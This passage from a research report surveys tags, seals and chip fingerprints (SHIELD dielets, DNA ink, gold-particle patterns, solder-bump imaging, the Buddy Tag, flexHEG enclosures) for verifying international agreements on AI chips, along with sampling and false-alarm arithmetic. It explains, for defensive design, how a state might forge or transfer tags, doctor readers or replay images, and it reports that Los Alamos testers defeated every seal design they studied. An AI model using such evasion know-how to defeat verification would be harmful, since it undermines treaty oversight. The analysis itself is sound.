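For a treaty, the weak point is the shared key, as in the IAEA's older electronic seals. Anyone with access to the server could program a second dielet to give the correct responses. Public-key signatures would prevent this, but they need more circuitry than the encryption SRI used. Authentication also shows only that the dielet is present. The dielet sits beside the main die in the package and has no connection to it that would reveal a swap, so detecting one depends on the dielet's sensors registering that the package has been opened. Kane and colleagues report a successful authentication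 but no tests of those sensors.

DARPA lists SHIELD as complete and names no chipmaker that has adopted the dielet. When the programme was in its final stages, AFCEA reported that another DARPA programme, AISS, would build on it. The dielet shows that a tag with full encryption can fit inside an ordinary chip package at negligible cost. An accelerator maker could therefore add one to every package it assembles, though the dielet is not evidence that makers want to do so.

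### DNA marking

Only one of these technologies, an ink containing plant DNA, reached large-scale use. Applied DNA Sciences, a company in New York State, made the ink, and the US Defense Logistics Agency used it to mark the microcircuits it buys for the armed forces. The agency required the marking from November 2012 and began marking microcircuits at its own test centre in December 2014, according to SAM Daily (2021), a digest of federal contract notices. Jones (2016), in *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention*, reports that more than 700,000 marked microcircuits were in circulation by September 2016. The test centre had marked more than 120,000. Dhanuskodi and colleagues repeat the larger figure.

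The DNA mark links a chip to its vendor and contract. That is enough to trace a bad batch, but a treaty tag has to distinguish each chip from all the others. DNA is also a poor choice for a tag that a government might try to forge. Applied DNA's core technology, the polymerase chain reaction, detects a piece of DNA by making millions of copies of it. In principle, a state laboratory could use the same reaction to copy the DNA in a trace of ink from one chip and mark other chips with it.

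The marking ran into commercial trouble before anyone had to consider such an attack. In Military Embedded Systems, an industry source named Mathiesen says that most manufacturers would probably refuse to honour the warranty on a marked chip, because someone had altered it after it left the factory. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, a chip supplier, says that authorised suppliers refused to use the ink and withdrew. Independent brokers could then raise their prices, and by Deisz's account the agency's costs for these parts doubled in six quarters. Rochester competes with those brokers, so it has an interest in this account. Still, a treaty that required a mark on every accelerator would raise the same warranty question for far more expensive chips.

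Applied DNA Sciences gave up its DNA tagging and security business in February 2025. It cut about a fifth of its workforce, mostly from that segment, and said it would continue to serve some existing customers (Applied DNA Sciences, *Announces Exit of DNA Tagging and Security Products and Services Business Segment*, 2025). One obstacle, according to SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business*, was the need for dedicated readers, when rival products needed only a smartphone camera. The company has since turned to holding cryptocurrency (Applied DNA Sciences, *Applied DNA Rebrands as BNB Plus Corp*).

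The Defense Logistics Agency's *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026), an April notice, requests information on new or alternative technologies at least as good as DNA marking. A more detailed summary, the agency's *RFI* (2026), specifies a durable mark that does not damage the chip, and capacity to mark up to 10,000 devices in seven days. At that rate, marking a million accelerators would take almost two years. The episode also shows that a tag's supplier can leave the market long before the tagged chips wear out, and a treaty would have to plan for that.

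### Gold nanoparticles and simulated tampering

In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (2024), Wilson, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University worked on how to tell natural wear on a random pattern from deliberate damage, a problem that Sandia had left open. To make their pattern, they put a drop of liquid containing 75-nanometre gold particles on clean silicon and let it dry, which left the particles scattered at random. Under a microscope at 1,500 times magnification, lit so that the background stays dark, the particles show up as bright spots. Each image covers about 0.09 by 0.07 millimetres and contains 79 of them on average.

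Software measures the distance between every pair of spots. The table of distances stays the same if the camera shifts or rotates, so the inspector does not need to align the camera exactly. A neural network called RAPTOR compares the tables from before and after a chip is shipped. It matches the spots by size, then classifies the changes as likely wear or likely tampering.

RAPTOR was right 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for the best conventional method, which averages the distance from each spot to its nearest counterpart. But Wilson and colleagues simulated the tampering on a computer. They had 40 real microscope images, which they used mainly to train the software that finds the spots. For the tampering test, they generated random patterns and moved the points. To simulate natural wear, they shifted each point by a random amount of around five percent of the image's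 width. To simulate tampering, they shifted the points by varying amounts, tore the pattern along a line, and filled the gap with new particles at the original density.

The network was trained and tested on the same kinds of damage, and the reported accuracy is the best that each method reached during validation. A real cheat might try something else, such as copying the pattern, which the simulation does not include. The particles lie on a flat surface, and chip factories routinely place small metal dots on silicon. A copy with every dot within a few nanometres of its proper place would show none of the tears or drift that RAPTOR was trained to detect, although the forger would also have to match the brightness and size of each spot.

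The experiments used bare silicon, so it is unknown how the gold would hold up on moulded plastic or a hot metal lid. The Purdue Research Foundation now offers the method for licence in *ML Assisted Authentication via Tampered Optical Responses*, which lists a US patent filing from June 2025. The foundation rates the technology at readiness level 4 out of nine, meaning it has worked in a laboratory.

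### Packages with several dies

An accelerator's package holds several dies, often from different companies, and a tag on the outside doesn't show whether all of them are genuine. Asadizanjani (2024) argues in *Defect-Pattern Leveraged Inherent Fingerprinting of Advanced IC Package with TRI* that combining chiplets, small dies designed to share a package, creates more opportunities for counterfeiting. Asadizanjani also notes that industry has not widely adopted physical unclonable functions after more than two decades of research, and attributes this partly to their sensitivity to temperature and ageing.

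One response is to image the solder bumps inside the package, which connect the dies to the layers beneath them. *BumpPrint* (2026) does this with an acoustic microscope, which forms a picture from reflected ultrasound. No two bumps solidify in exactly the same way. Software sorts them into types by brightness and shape, and the map of types identifies the package. The maker doesn't have to add any circuitry.

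The solder-bump fingerprint is the closest in this section to Fetter and Garwin's tag on the tank's turret. Unsoldering a die melts its bumps, so a replacement would have a new pattern. The main doubt is whether later readings will still match, which was also the problem with the ultrasonic tag for missiles, because solder changes and can crack over years of heating and cooling. An acoustic microscope normally needs water between the probe and the sample, so an inspector would have to take the accelerator out of its server. A metal lid would also reflect some of the sound before it reached the bumps.

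Varshney, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Fault-marking*, propose using the defects that manufacturing leaves in an advanced package as a fingerprint. They find the defects with thermoreflectance imaging, which measures tiny changes in how a surface reflects light as it warms. Defects are hard to reproduce on purpose, but some are likely to grow with use, so an old chip might no longer match its record.

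Other researchers have the package check itself electronically. In *ChipletQuake* (2025), one chiplet measures the impedance of the power wiring it shares with the others. Replacing a neighbouring chiplet or tampering with the interposer, the layer that connects them, should change the reading. The chiplets need no direct signal connection. *InterPUF* (2026) measures small random differences in how long signals take to cross the interposer. Its developers have tested it only in simulation.

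Someone then has to compare these measurements with the enrolled ones, but chip companies do not want to reveal their measurements to one another. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and colleagues, 2025) uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result together while keeping their own data secret. The later *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the calculation over several chiplets, so that no single chiplet has to be trustworthy. In five test designs, it took less than a microsecond and added as little as 0.48 percent to the chip area.

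Like those companies, rival states don't want to reveal their secrets or rely on each other's hardware. But the cryptography runs on circuits inside the package, and if the host helped make all of them, they could be designed to give the same false answer. An acoustic microscope belongs to the inspector, and its readings don't depend on anything the package reports about itself.

Some new packages place optical links beside the processor, and these links can carry fingerprints too. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes etching an identifying structure into the silicon that carries the light. The structure filters light in a characteristic way, and nobody can remove it without damaging the device, which protects against transfer. The protection against copying is weaker because the factory makes the structure with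 its ordinary lithography, so a forger with the design and similar equipment could make another.

### How the systems compare

The fingerprints for multi-die packages are at an early stage, so the table covers only the five better-documented systems. No developer of these five reports testing its system against an attacker with a government's resources.

| System | Size | What it authenticates | Reader | Tested accuracy | Assumed attacker |
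|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFOIL | 2 mm square window on the package | Texture of the moulded plastic | Microscope camera, $40 to $390 | No errors between different moulds; at worst, 10% of same-mould chips accepted along with 90% of genuine ones | Counterfeiter seeking a profit |
| Terahertz tag | 4.2 mm² | Glue between the tag and the object | 263 GHz transmitter and receiver, within about 4 cm and 10° | 99.34% on 153 pairs of readings | Someone who moves the tag to a fake |
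| SHIELD dielet | 0.1 mm square | Secret key in the dielet | Radio probe connected to a server | Successful demonstration, no error rate given | Counterfeiter seeking a profit |
| DNA marking | Spot of ink | Vendor and contract | Dedicated DNA reader | No error rate given | Seller of counterfeit parts |
| RAPTOR | About 0.09 × 0.07 mm | Positions and sizes of gold particles | Microscope at 1,500× | 97.6% on simulated tampering | Someone who tears and refills the pattern |

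## Who makes, applies and checks the tag

Rivals can accept a match between a tag and its reference image as evidence only if both sides trust how the tag and image were made and how the reading was taken. If the tag doesn't match, the inspecting party will accuse the host of cheating, and the host can reply that the inspectors brought a faulty tag or altered the image. Even if the tag matches, the inspecting party has to consider whether the host tampered with the reader. The two sides can prevent many of these disputes by agreeing in advance who supplies the materials, applies the tag, keeps the records and takes the readings.

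### Applying the tag

Neither side will want to rely on the other's materials. The inspectors' kit could damage the chip or conceal a transmitter, and the host's resin could be a mixture that peels off in one piece. One solution is for the inspectors to bring more sealed kits than they need. The host picks some at random and takes them apart, and the inspectors use the rest.

The host's staff can apply the tag while an inspector watches, as Sandia's designers expected at some sites. This arrangement suits a particle tag better than a crimped seal, because the person spreading the resin can't control where the flakes land. The inspector should also watch the host clean the surface, since a film applied over a trace of grease might lift off in one piece. The inspector should then keep the tag in sight until someone has taken the reference images.

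A tag preserves only what the two sides established about the object when they applied it. In the warhead dismantlement procedures that Weeks and colleagues describe, the inspecting party first measures the object's radiation with an instrument that shows only "yes" or "no", which keeps the weapon's design secret. Tags and seals then allow both sides to rely on that result later. The equivalent for a chip would be to examine it just before tagging, or to dissect others from the same batch.

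Some hosts forbid any contact with the object, whether by a tag or by the device that reads it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, note that a host may refuse tags on warheads over safety or performance concerns, and may treat the warheads' locations and movements as secret. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, write that reading a tag from a distance also shortens the time inspectors spend in hazardous or restricted areas. A data-centre operator would have more ordinary objections, such as static electricity, lost computing time and voided warranties. An inspector close enough to touch a chip could also see how the operator connects its machines.

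### Keeping the reference images

The inspecting party and the host should each keep a copy of the reference images. If only the inspecting party has them, the host can claim that the inspectors altered one to fabricate a violation. If only the host has them, it can replace an image of the genuine tag with an image of a forgery. Both parties can also sign a hash of each image, which is a short number calculated from the image file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes.

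Keeping the images secret from the host achieves little, because the host has the tag itself and can photograph it for years. The inspecting party could, however, take a few extra images under lamp angles that it doesn't disclose. A forger who had matched only the known angles would then fail. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, points out that the IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret. But a host can't check an accusation based on a secret image. The inspecting party could reduce that problem by giving the host a hash of each secret image on the first day, which would later prove that the image was not fabricated.

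### Trusting the reader

A modern tag reader contains a camera sensor, a processor and software, so inspectors who use one to check the tag on a verification chip are relying on other chips to authenticate it. A doctored reader could accept one particular forgery and work normally on every other tag.

Weeks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approval for inspection equipment. The host certifies that it meets the site's safety, security and operating rules, and the inspecting party authenticates it by establishing that it is genuine and unaltered. These approvals interfere with each other. The host usually certifies equipment with no inspector present, which gives it an opportunity to alter the equipment, and many of the tests an inspector would like to run afterwards void the certification. After the host had certified one of the team's own devices, nobody could attach a computer to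 it, so someone had to type its secret key into a database by hand.

Ideally, any alteration would be obvious to the inspector on site. This often isn't possible, so Weeks and colleagues suggest that the inspector choose one or more copies of the equipment at random and examine them elsewhere. If the inspecting party finds tampering, it discards all the data from the equipment it used at the site. The host would then probably get no credit for anything it did under the treaty in that period.

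Duplicate readers make it harder for the host to get a doctored one past the inspectors. Suppose the host has had access to ten identical readers, the inspectors draw one at random to use and another to take apart, and taking a reader apart always reveals any alteration. The host does best by doctoring five of the ten. The chance that the inspectors use a doctored reader and dissect a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. If they dissect three readers, the host's best chance falls to about 13 percent. The host's real chances would be higher, because inspectors could easily miss an alteration inside a reader's own chips.

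Inspectors can also carry test tags, including imperfect copies of one another, and check them among the day's other tags. These would expose a reader that accepts every tag, but not one doctored to accept a single forgery.

It also helps if the reader only takes pictures and each side compares them on its own computer. A doctored reader then can't simply report a match. It would have to produce a false picture, most easily by replaying the reference image. An inspector could guard against replay by placing a small, unpredictable object at the edge of the view.

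Weeks and colleagues used a similar idea to protect analogue video. Ordinary cryptographic methods can't authenticate an analogue signal, and editing software makes an unprotected one easy to fake, so the team placed a clock in front of the camera. Its lights displayed the time and a code calculated from the time and a secret key. A replayed recording would show the wrong time, and a host without the key couldn't produce the right codes. But in the 2011 exercise, the clock was too far away for the camera to resolve the individual lights reliably. The team concluded that inspectors should use digital equipment whenever they can.

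That advice applies to live video, where someone could intercept the signal on its way to the recorder. For still photographs, a mechanical film camera needs no chips and leaves a negative that both sides can examine. Inspectors could use a digital reader for quick results and also photograph some tags on film, with one negative for each side. Each side would still have to scan its negative and compare it by computer to detect small differences, but it could do so at home with equipment it chose. The slow development that made film unattractive for missiles would matter less for a cross-check.

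### Taking tags to a laboratory

Tolk expected that randomly removing tags for laboratory study would simplify field inspections and deter most forgers. A forger who expects only a field reader has to match just what that reader measures. If a laboratory might also examine the tag, the copy needs the right minerals, resin and internal structure, and has to pass tests the forger may not know about.

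The IAEA uses a statistical procedure to determine how many metal cup seals inspectors should remove and replace, and which ones, according to Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards*.

The cost would be tolerable for accelerators. At $30,000 each, taking 230 from a fleet of a million would cost about $7 million, or 0.02 percent of the fleet's value. Hosts might worry more about secrets leaving with the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage drives before transporting chips to a neutral inspection site. A neutral site would also let the host's experts watch the analysis, making it harder to claim later that the laboratory had damaged the tag.

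Removal is more disruptive for a verification chip, because dissecting it puts it out of service. The parties would need approved spares and would have to guard them as carefully as the chips in use.

### The Buddy Tag

If a host won't let anyone attach a tag, the Buddy Tag may still let inspectors count its items. Sandia proposed these separately kept tokens in the early 1990s for missiles, and DeLand and colleagues at Sandia and Princeton adapted them for warheads. They deliberately relaxed one of Fetter and Garwin's requirements, that nobody should be able to move a tag from one item to another undetected. The scheme works as follows:

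1. The inspecting party gives the host exactly one token for each declared item.
2. The host keeps a token near each item, without assigning particular tokens to particular items. When an item moves to another site, a token goes with it.
3. The inspecting party announces an inspection at short notice. The site stops or severely restricts traffic in and out, and the host switches on its tokens within a fixed time.
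4. Inspectors arrive and check that each token is genuine and that nobody has opened it. A green light means that the token has not moved during the notice period.
5. They count the items by sight, without touching them. More items than tokens means a violation.

Suppose a treaty allows 100 items and a host has 120, with 60 at each of two sites. The host has 100 tokens, one for each allowed item, and keeps 50 at each site. Inspectors who visit either site will find ten items without tokens. To hide the excess, the host would need to bring ten tokens from the other site, but the tokens' motion sensors would reveal the move.

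The prototype used a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer and a sensor unit with accelerometers, gyroscopes and inclinometers. It had to raise an alarm if moved more than one metre, but not if moved less than 75 centimetres. DeLand and colleagues acknowledge that these limits were arbitrary and that telling stealthy movement from ordinary vibration remains hard. One reviewer suggested satellite positioning instead, with receivers that cost less than $20 and are accurate to about 2.5 metres. That accuracy should be enough to tell one site from another, but such receivers work poorly inside buildings.

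Reviewers also pointed out that the scheme depends completely on the token's tamper protection and unique identifier. DeLand and colleagues proposed a reflective particle tag for the identifier and a metal box with a loop seal for the housing. The scheme therefore still has the difficulties of tags and seals, but the token contains no secrets, and inspectors can handle it and take it apart.

The Buddy Tag could help count accelerator chips under a cap, but probably not by tagging each one. The prototype's motion sensor cost several thousand dollars, and its custom housing cost about the same. Fetter and Garwin thought a tagging system should cost a few percent of the price of the items it covers, which for a $30,000 accelerator would be around $1,000. One token for each full server rack would be more realistic.

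Small items are also harder to monitor. DeLand and colleagues warn that warheads are harder to monitor than missiles because more rooms could hold one and because it is harder to ensure that none leaves during the notice period. Their scheme depends on monitoring the site, but they did not work out how to do it. An accelerator fits in a backpack, so guards would have to search everyone leaving the building.

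Inspectors would also have difficulty seeing what they were counting, because an empty server case looks like a full one from the outside. This makes the Buddy Tag's known weakness, that a host can substitute mock-ups, worse for chips than for warheads. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing containers or measuring randomly chosen items. For accelerators, inspectors could have a randomly chosen server run a calculation that only working chips could finish in time, provided the server can't use other computers over a network. They could also compare a data centre's expected power use with its actual use, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists as a way to look for undeclared chips.

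The Buddy Tag can't protect a verification chip, because it confirms only that the number of items is right, not that a particular one is still there. A host that won't allow any contact with such a chip would at least have to let inspectors read a tag on it from a distance.

### What independent seal tests led to

Laboratories that design tags and seals have a stake in their success, so tests by other teams are especially useful. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 244 seal designs in depth and defeated all of them, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. Expensive electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, at least as people then designed and used them (Johnston, 2006, in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

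Johnston still thought that seals were worth using. About 60 percent of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Some required small changes to the seal, but more often the remedy was to change how people installed and checked it:

- **Training.** Inspectors need to know the weaknesses of the particular seal in front of them and look for signs of the likeliest attacks. Manufacturers are reluctant to publish this information because they fear losing sales.
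- **Comparison.** Most inspectors have no genuine seal to hold beside the one they are checking.
- **Disposal.** Used seals are a source of parts for counterfeits, so users should keep track of them and destroy them.
- **Physical examination.** Inspectors with electronic readers tend to believe the machine even when the seal shows obvious damage.

Experience alone does not make someone good at detecting tampering. At a conference on security seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to pick out food and medicine packages that someone had opened, and did no better than chance. In another test, volunteers judged whether impressions in clay were genuine or counterfeit, and got nearly a third wrong. They called far too many counterfeit, even though they knew that most were genuine. A treaty inspector who made the same mistake would wrongly accuse an honest host of cheating.

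Johnston's team also designed seals that hold a secret code and erase it when someone opens the container. A cheat then has no alarm record to hide, and a replacement seal is useless without the code. The chance of guessing a four-byte code is about one in 4.3 billion. The inspector has to report the code to headquarters, which also proves that the inspector checked the seal. Johnston thought that a modest seal used carefully could protect better than a sophisticated one used badly.

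These results are 20 years old, and some of the seals have since changed. They don't give a failure rate for reflective particle tags, but they suggest that the parties to a treaty should pay for outside testing of the whole procedure, including the inspectors, before relying on it.

### How many tags to read

Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating without reading every tag. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that they check random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. The number of readings they need depends on the number of chips (*N*), the number with a forged, transferred or otherwise bad tag (*M*), the chance that a reading exposes a bad tag (*d*), and the chance of detection that the inspecting party wants (*p*).

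One random reading exposes a bad tag with probability *dM/N*. The chance that *n* readings all fail to do so is therefore (1 − *dM/N*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − dM/N)

If 10,000 of a million chips have bad tags, 230 readings give a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one, provided the reader catches every bad tag it checks. If it catches half, 460 readings are needed. The IAEA counts 90 percent as its high level of verification. Its formula, which is slightly different and assumes no measurement error, gives 231 readings for the first case. The agency's medium level, 50 percent, would take 69 readings.

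| Bad tags among 1,000,000 | Readings if the reader catches all | Readings if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,605 |
| 100 | 23,025 | 46,051 |

The number of tags inspectors must read depends much more on the share of bad tags than on the size of the fleet. If one percent of the tags in a fleet of ten million were bad, reading 230 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is a poor way to check a small number of important chips. To have the same chance of finding one swapped verification chip among 1,000, inspectors would have to check 900, so they might as well check them all.

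For particle tags on chips, nobody has measured *d* against careful forgeries, since Sandia's published reader tests compared only ordinary tags. The formula also assumes that each bad tag has the same independent chance of exposure. If the host can make forgeries that always pass, *d* is zero and no number of readings will expose them. The best protection against that is to study some of the sampled tags in a laboratory.

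The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and give the host no time to repair or replace the chosen chips. To find missing chips, they should draw serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. To find undeclared chips, they should pick chips on the data-centre floor and look them up in the register.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses a similar formula for a different violation, a secret training run. Here *M/N* is the share of chips that took part, and *d* is the chance that a chip kept an incriminating record. The inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads its logs and looks for physical tampering. With ten million chips in the world, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, because the run could use as few as 1,300 of those chips for a month. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips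 a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. At the same pace, one inspector could make the 230 tag readings in less than three months.

### False alarms and failed readings

The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm rate in its nuclear accounting tests at a small value such as one percent, which would be too high for tags. If each reading had a one percent false-alarm rate, an honest host would face at least one false alarm in 90 percent of inspections with 230 readings, as often as a perfect reader would catch a host with 10,000 bad tags. To keep the chance of any false alarm below five percent, the rate per reading must be below about one in 4,500. Sandia's 2010 trials could rule out only rates above about 0.25 percent, and a rate of 0.25 percent would produce at least one false alarm in 44 percent of inspections of that size.

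A mismatch should lead to further checks before anyone makes an accusation. The inspector could reread the tag, try a second reader and examine the film under a microscope, then send the tag to a laboratory if it still doesn't match. The IAEA also draws up a follow-up sampling plan when it finds defects in the first sample. If one percent of the chips had bad tags, a larger sample would keep turning them up, while rereading should clear most isolated errors.

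Inspectors should retry a tag they can't read and, if it remains unreadable, give it the same further checks as a mismatch. If they could skip it and choose another chip, a host could protect its forgeries by smudging their labels. In the 2010 trials, 14 percent of readings failed. At that rate, inspectors would need about 268 attempts to complete 230 readings. A second attempt on each failed tag would cut the failures to about 2 percent, and a third to about 0.3 percent, if the attempts were independent, but a smudged label is likely to fail every time.

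### Robots that check seals

Robots could eventually make some of this work less tedious. Smartt and colleagues at Sandia are developing Inspecta, an assistant that runs on a phone and can work with Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. At present, IAEA inspectors compare the numbers on each metal cup seal and its container with a paper list. Inspecta reads both numbers through the phone's camera and ticks them off. It does all its processing on the phone because nuclear sites may not allow a network connection.

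Spot is meant to search a room for containers, walk to each one, find the seal and point the camera on its arm at the number. In 2024, the team was testing parts of this on 55-gallon drums in a mock inspection area. It had tried its method for working out a seal's angle only on simulated sensor data, and having Spot tug on the seal was still a future goal. The inspector still had to check the seal for tampering.

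Data centres have level floors and regular aisles, which should suit robots. A robot with a non-contact reader on its arm could perhaps read tags on the outside of servers, but someone would still have to open a server to reach the chips. If robots made it practical to read every tag in a fleet of a million, a false-alarm rate of one in 4,500 would produce over 200 false alarms in each round. Hosts might also object to the robot, because Spot carries cameras and a laser scanner that maps its surroundings. Its processors would need the same certification and authentication as any other reader.

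## Proposals to use tags and seals on AI chips

Researchers who design AI agreements propose using tags and seals at every level from the die to the data-centre building, but they seldom describe the tags and seals themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in some detail how inspectors would use them. Baker wrote that the plan was meant to show that methods with a good record in nuclear arms control could keep track of a country's AI chips, and that it was not a policy suggestion.

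### Looking for missing, hidden and altered chips

Under Baker's imagined agreement, every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier. States report each chip's identifier, location and specifications to an international body. They may keep data-centre-quality chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except when the chips are briefly in transit.

Inspectors pick chips at random from the register to find missing ones, and from the server-room floor to find undeclared ones. They also check that nobody has altered the chips they see. An operator who had diverted a chip might claim to have just shipped it elsewhere, so Baker suggested that sites hold each chip for a minimum period. Inspectors also count the chips in the server rooms and watch the exits, in case someone removes chips from a room before inspectors have searched it.

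These checks are only as reliable as the chip's identifier. When inspectors request a chip by number, the host chooses which object to bring. If the number is only printed on the chip, the host can print it on a spare, or show one chip twice under two numbers. When inspectors pick a chip on the floor themselves, an undeclared chip will pass if it carries the number of a declared chip in another building, unless they happen to read both. A tag that is hard to copy or move would close these gaps, but Baker asks only for a unique identifier among the chip's design features.

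Baker also leaves open how an inspector would recognise an altered chip. The plan also uses video surveillance and human sources, such as interviews and tips, to guard against tampering. Baker thinks that the inspections and the checks for hidden chips could together have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a large violation. This assumes that an alteration leaves a mark that inspectors can find without destroying the chip. They would also have to find it quickly, because Baker estimates that they would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year in a world with 2.5 billion usable chips, far more than exist now.

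The plan also covers the end of a chip's life, when a host might report that it had melted chips it kept. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the host could store old chips until they were obsolete. Inspectors have a further reason to watch if the chips are tagged, because genuine tags could be taken from dead chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes similar visits, in which inspectors would catalogue the identifiers in a data centre, compare them with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. They could also read the chips' activity logs and check the site's total computing power. Wasil and colleagues call the IAEA's tamper-evident seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in this detail.

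The IAEA precedent suits routine inspection work, since the agency's inspectors already check numbered devices at sites that other people run. It suits chips less well, because a seal on a server would give no evidence that the chips inside were sound when the seal was applied. Wasil and colleagues list hidden hardware and doctored logs among the ways to evade a data-centre inspection, but they don't list forged identifiers or transplanted seals.

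### Identifiers that a government could not easily forge

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement. They warn, "Basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust." They want to authenticate each chip with a secret cryptographic key or a physical unclonable function.

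Nobody can unglue a key on the die and stick it on another chip, so the die is the right place for it by Fetter and Garwin's reasoning about the tank turret. The key also lets the chip identify itself over a network, without an inspector present. But anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device, which will then pass as the original. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem for their plan to locate chips by timing their replies to distant servers. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could prevent the most capable governments from extracting one.

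A particle tag has the opposite weakness to a key, because a forger can study the whole tag but still has to build the copy. An agreement could require both, so that a forger would have to extract the key and copy or move the tag.

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and put in place. They have low confidence in most of these estimates. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

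They rate chip identity as high, at one to three years. They also rate counting chips and checking identifiers in data centres as high, but at less than a year. Inspections could therefore begin a year or two before the identifiers were hard to forge. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and on watching the chips closely.

Tamper-evident chips also get a high rating, with a wide range of one to five years. This category includes video surveillance, seals or special packaging on the chips, and possibly remote checks. Some versions would require new chips, while others could be added to existing ones, given temporary access. Scher and Thiergart consider checking for tampering "Easy if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with," so the seal or package is still the hard part.

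Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre's accelerators into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only a slow link to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. They would use inspections and cameras to make sure that nobody added a faster cable. Seals on the unused network ports could also help with this, and they would be much easier to design than seals for a chip package.

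### Putting the accelerator in a box

Instead of sealing the package, an enclosure can protect the whole accelerator or the server around it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in *Part II* of a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexHEG consists of a "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator and checks that its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering.

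The enclosure could fit tightly around the chip, which would leave less surface to attack. Petrie and Aarne think that a larger enclosure might still be important, to keep tools away from the chip's surface. They also distinguish between enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that respond to it, depending on what the agreement needs:

- **Checking past use.** Evidence of tampering is enough. A host that wants to stay in the agreement while secretly breaking it can't afford to leave many damaged enclosures for inspectors to find.
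- **Guaranteeing future use.** A host that has decided to leave the agreement no longer cares about broken seals. The enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor or steal its keys.

An enclosure that disables the accelerator does more than a seal, but a false alarm destroys the accelerator rather than leading to another inspection. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a fleet of a million accelerators would lose 1,000 a year, worth about $30 million at $30,000 each.

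Petrie and Aarne compare adding flexHEGs to existing accelerators with building them into new ones. An added guarantee processor would be available sooner and would depend less on the chip's manufacturer. But an attacker might find it easier to detach from the accelerator than a built-in one, which is the old problem of tag transfer that the enclosure is partly meant to prevent. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full change would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between late 2030 and late 2034 if manufacturers started work in January 2027.

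To suit a working data centre, the design must also interfere little with air or liquid cooling and rarely raise false alarms. If technicians can't open the enclosure for maintenance, the data centre must tolerate some failed hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and perhaps 20 percent with high-level support.

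They wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Scher and Thiergart rate the full design as medium, at two to five years. They are more optimistic about a version that puts a separate secure processor beside the accelerator inside a protective box, which they think might take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit.

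### Seals on the monitoring equipment

In 2025 Baker and colleagues from RAND (a US research institute) and elsewhere published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside AI chips; network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines; sensors such as power meters; whistleblowers; interviews with staff; and national intelligence.

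Tags and seals support several of these methods. When inspectors trace accelerators from the factory to destruction, they could use cameras and "hard-to-spoof, unique IDs". Each network tap or sensor would have a tamper-evident enclosure, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample. Baker and colleagues also consider tamper-proof server enclosures that stop accelerators from running forbidden work, but list designing and manufacturing these enclosures as an open research problem. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

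Seals suit monitoring equipment better than accelerators. There are fewer devices to seal if each one covers a whole server or rack, and technicians have less reason to open them. The treaty's parties can also design the housing with a flat surface for a tag and a place to thread a loop. The disadvantage is that each device matters more, as with any verification chip.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues also favour separate equipment. In one scheme, data centres install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and the parties set up a shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared data centre runs checks on confidential material without revealing it. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate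 is for the whole system, with no separate figure for tags or seals.

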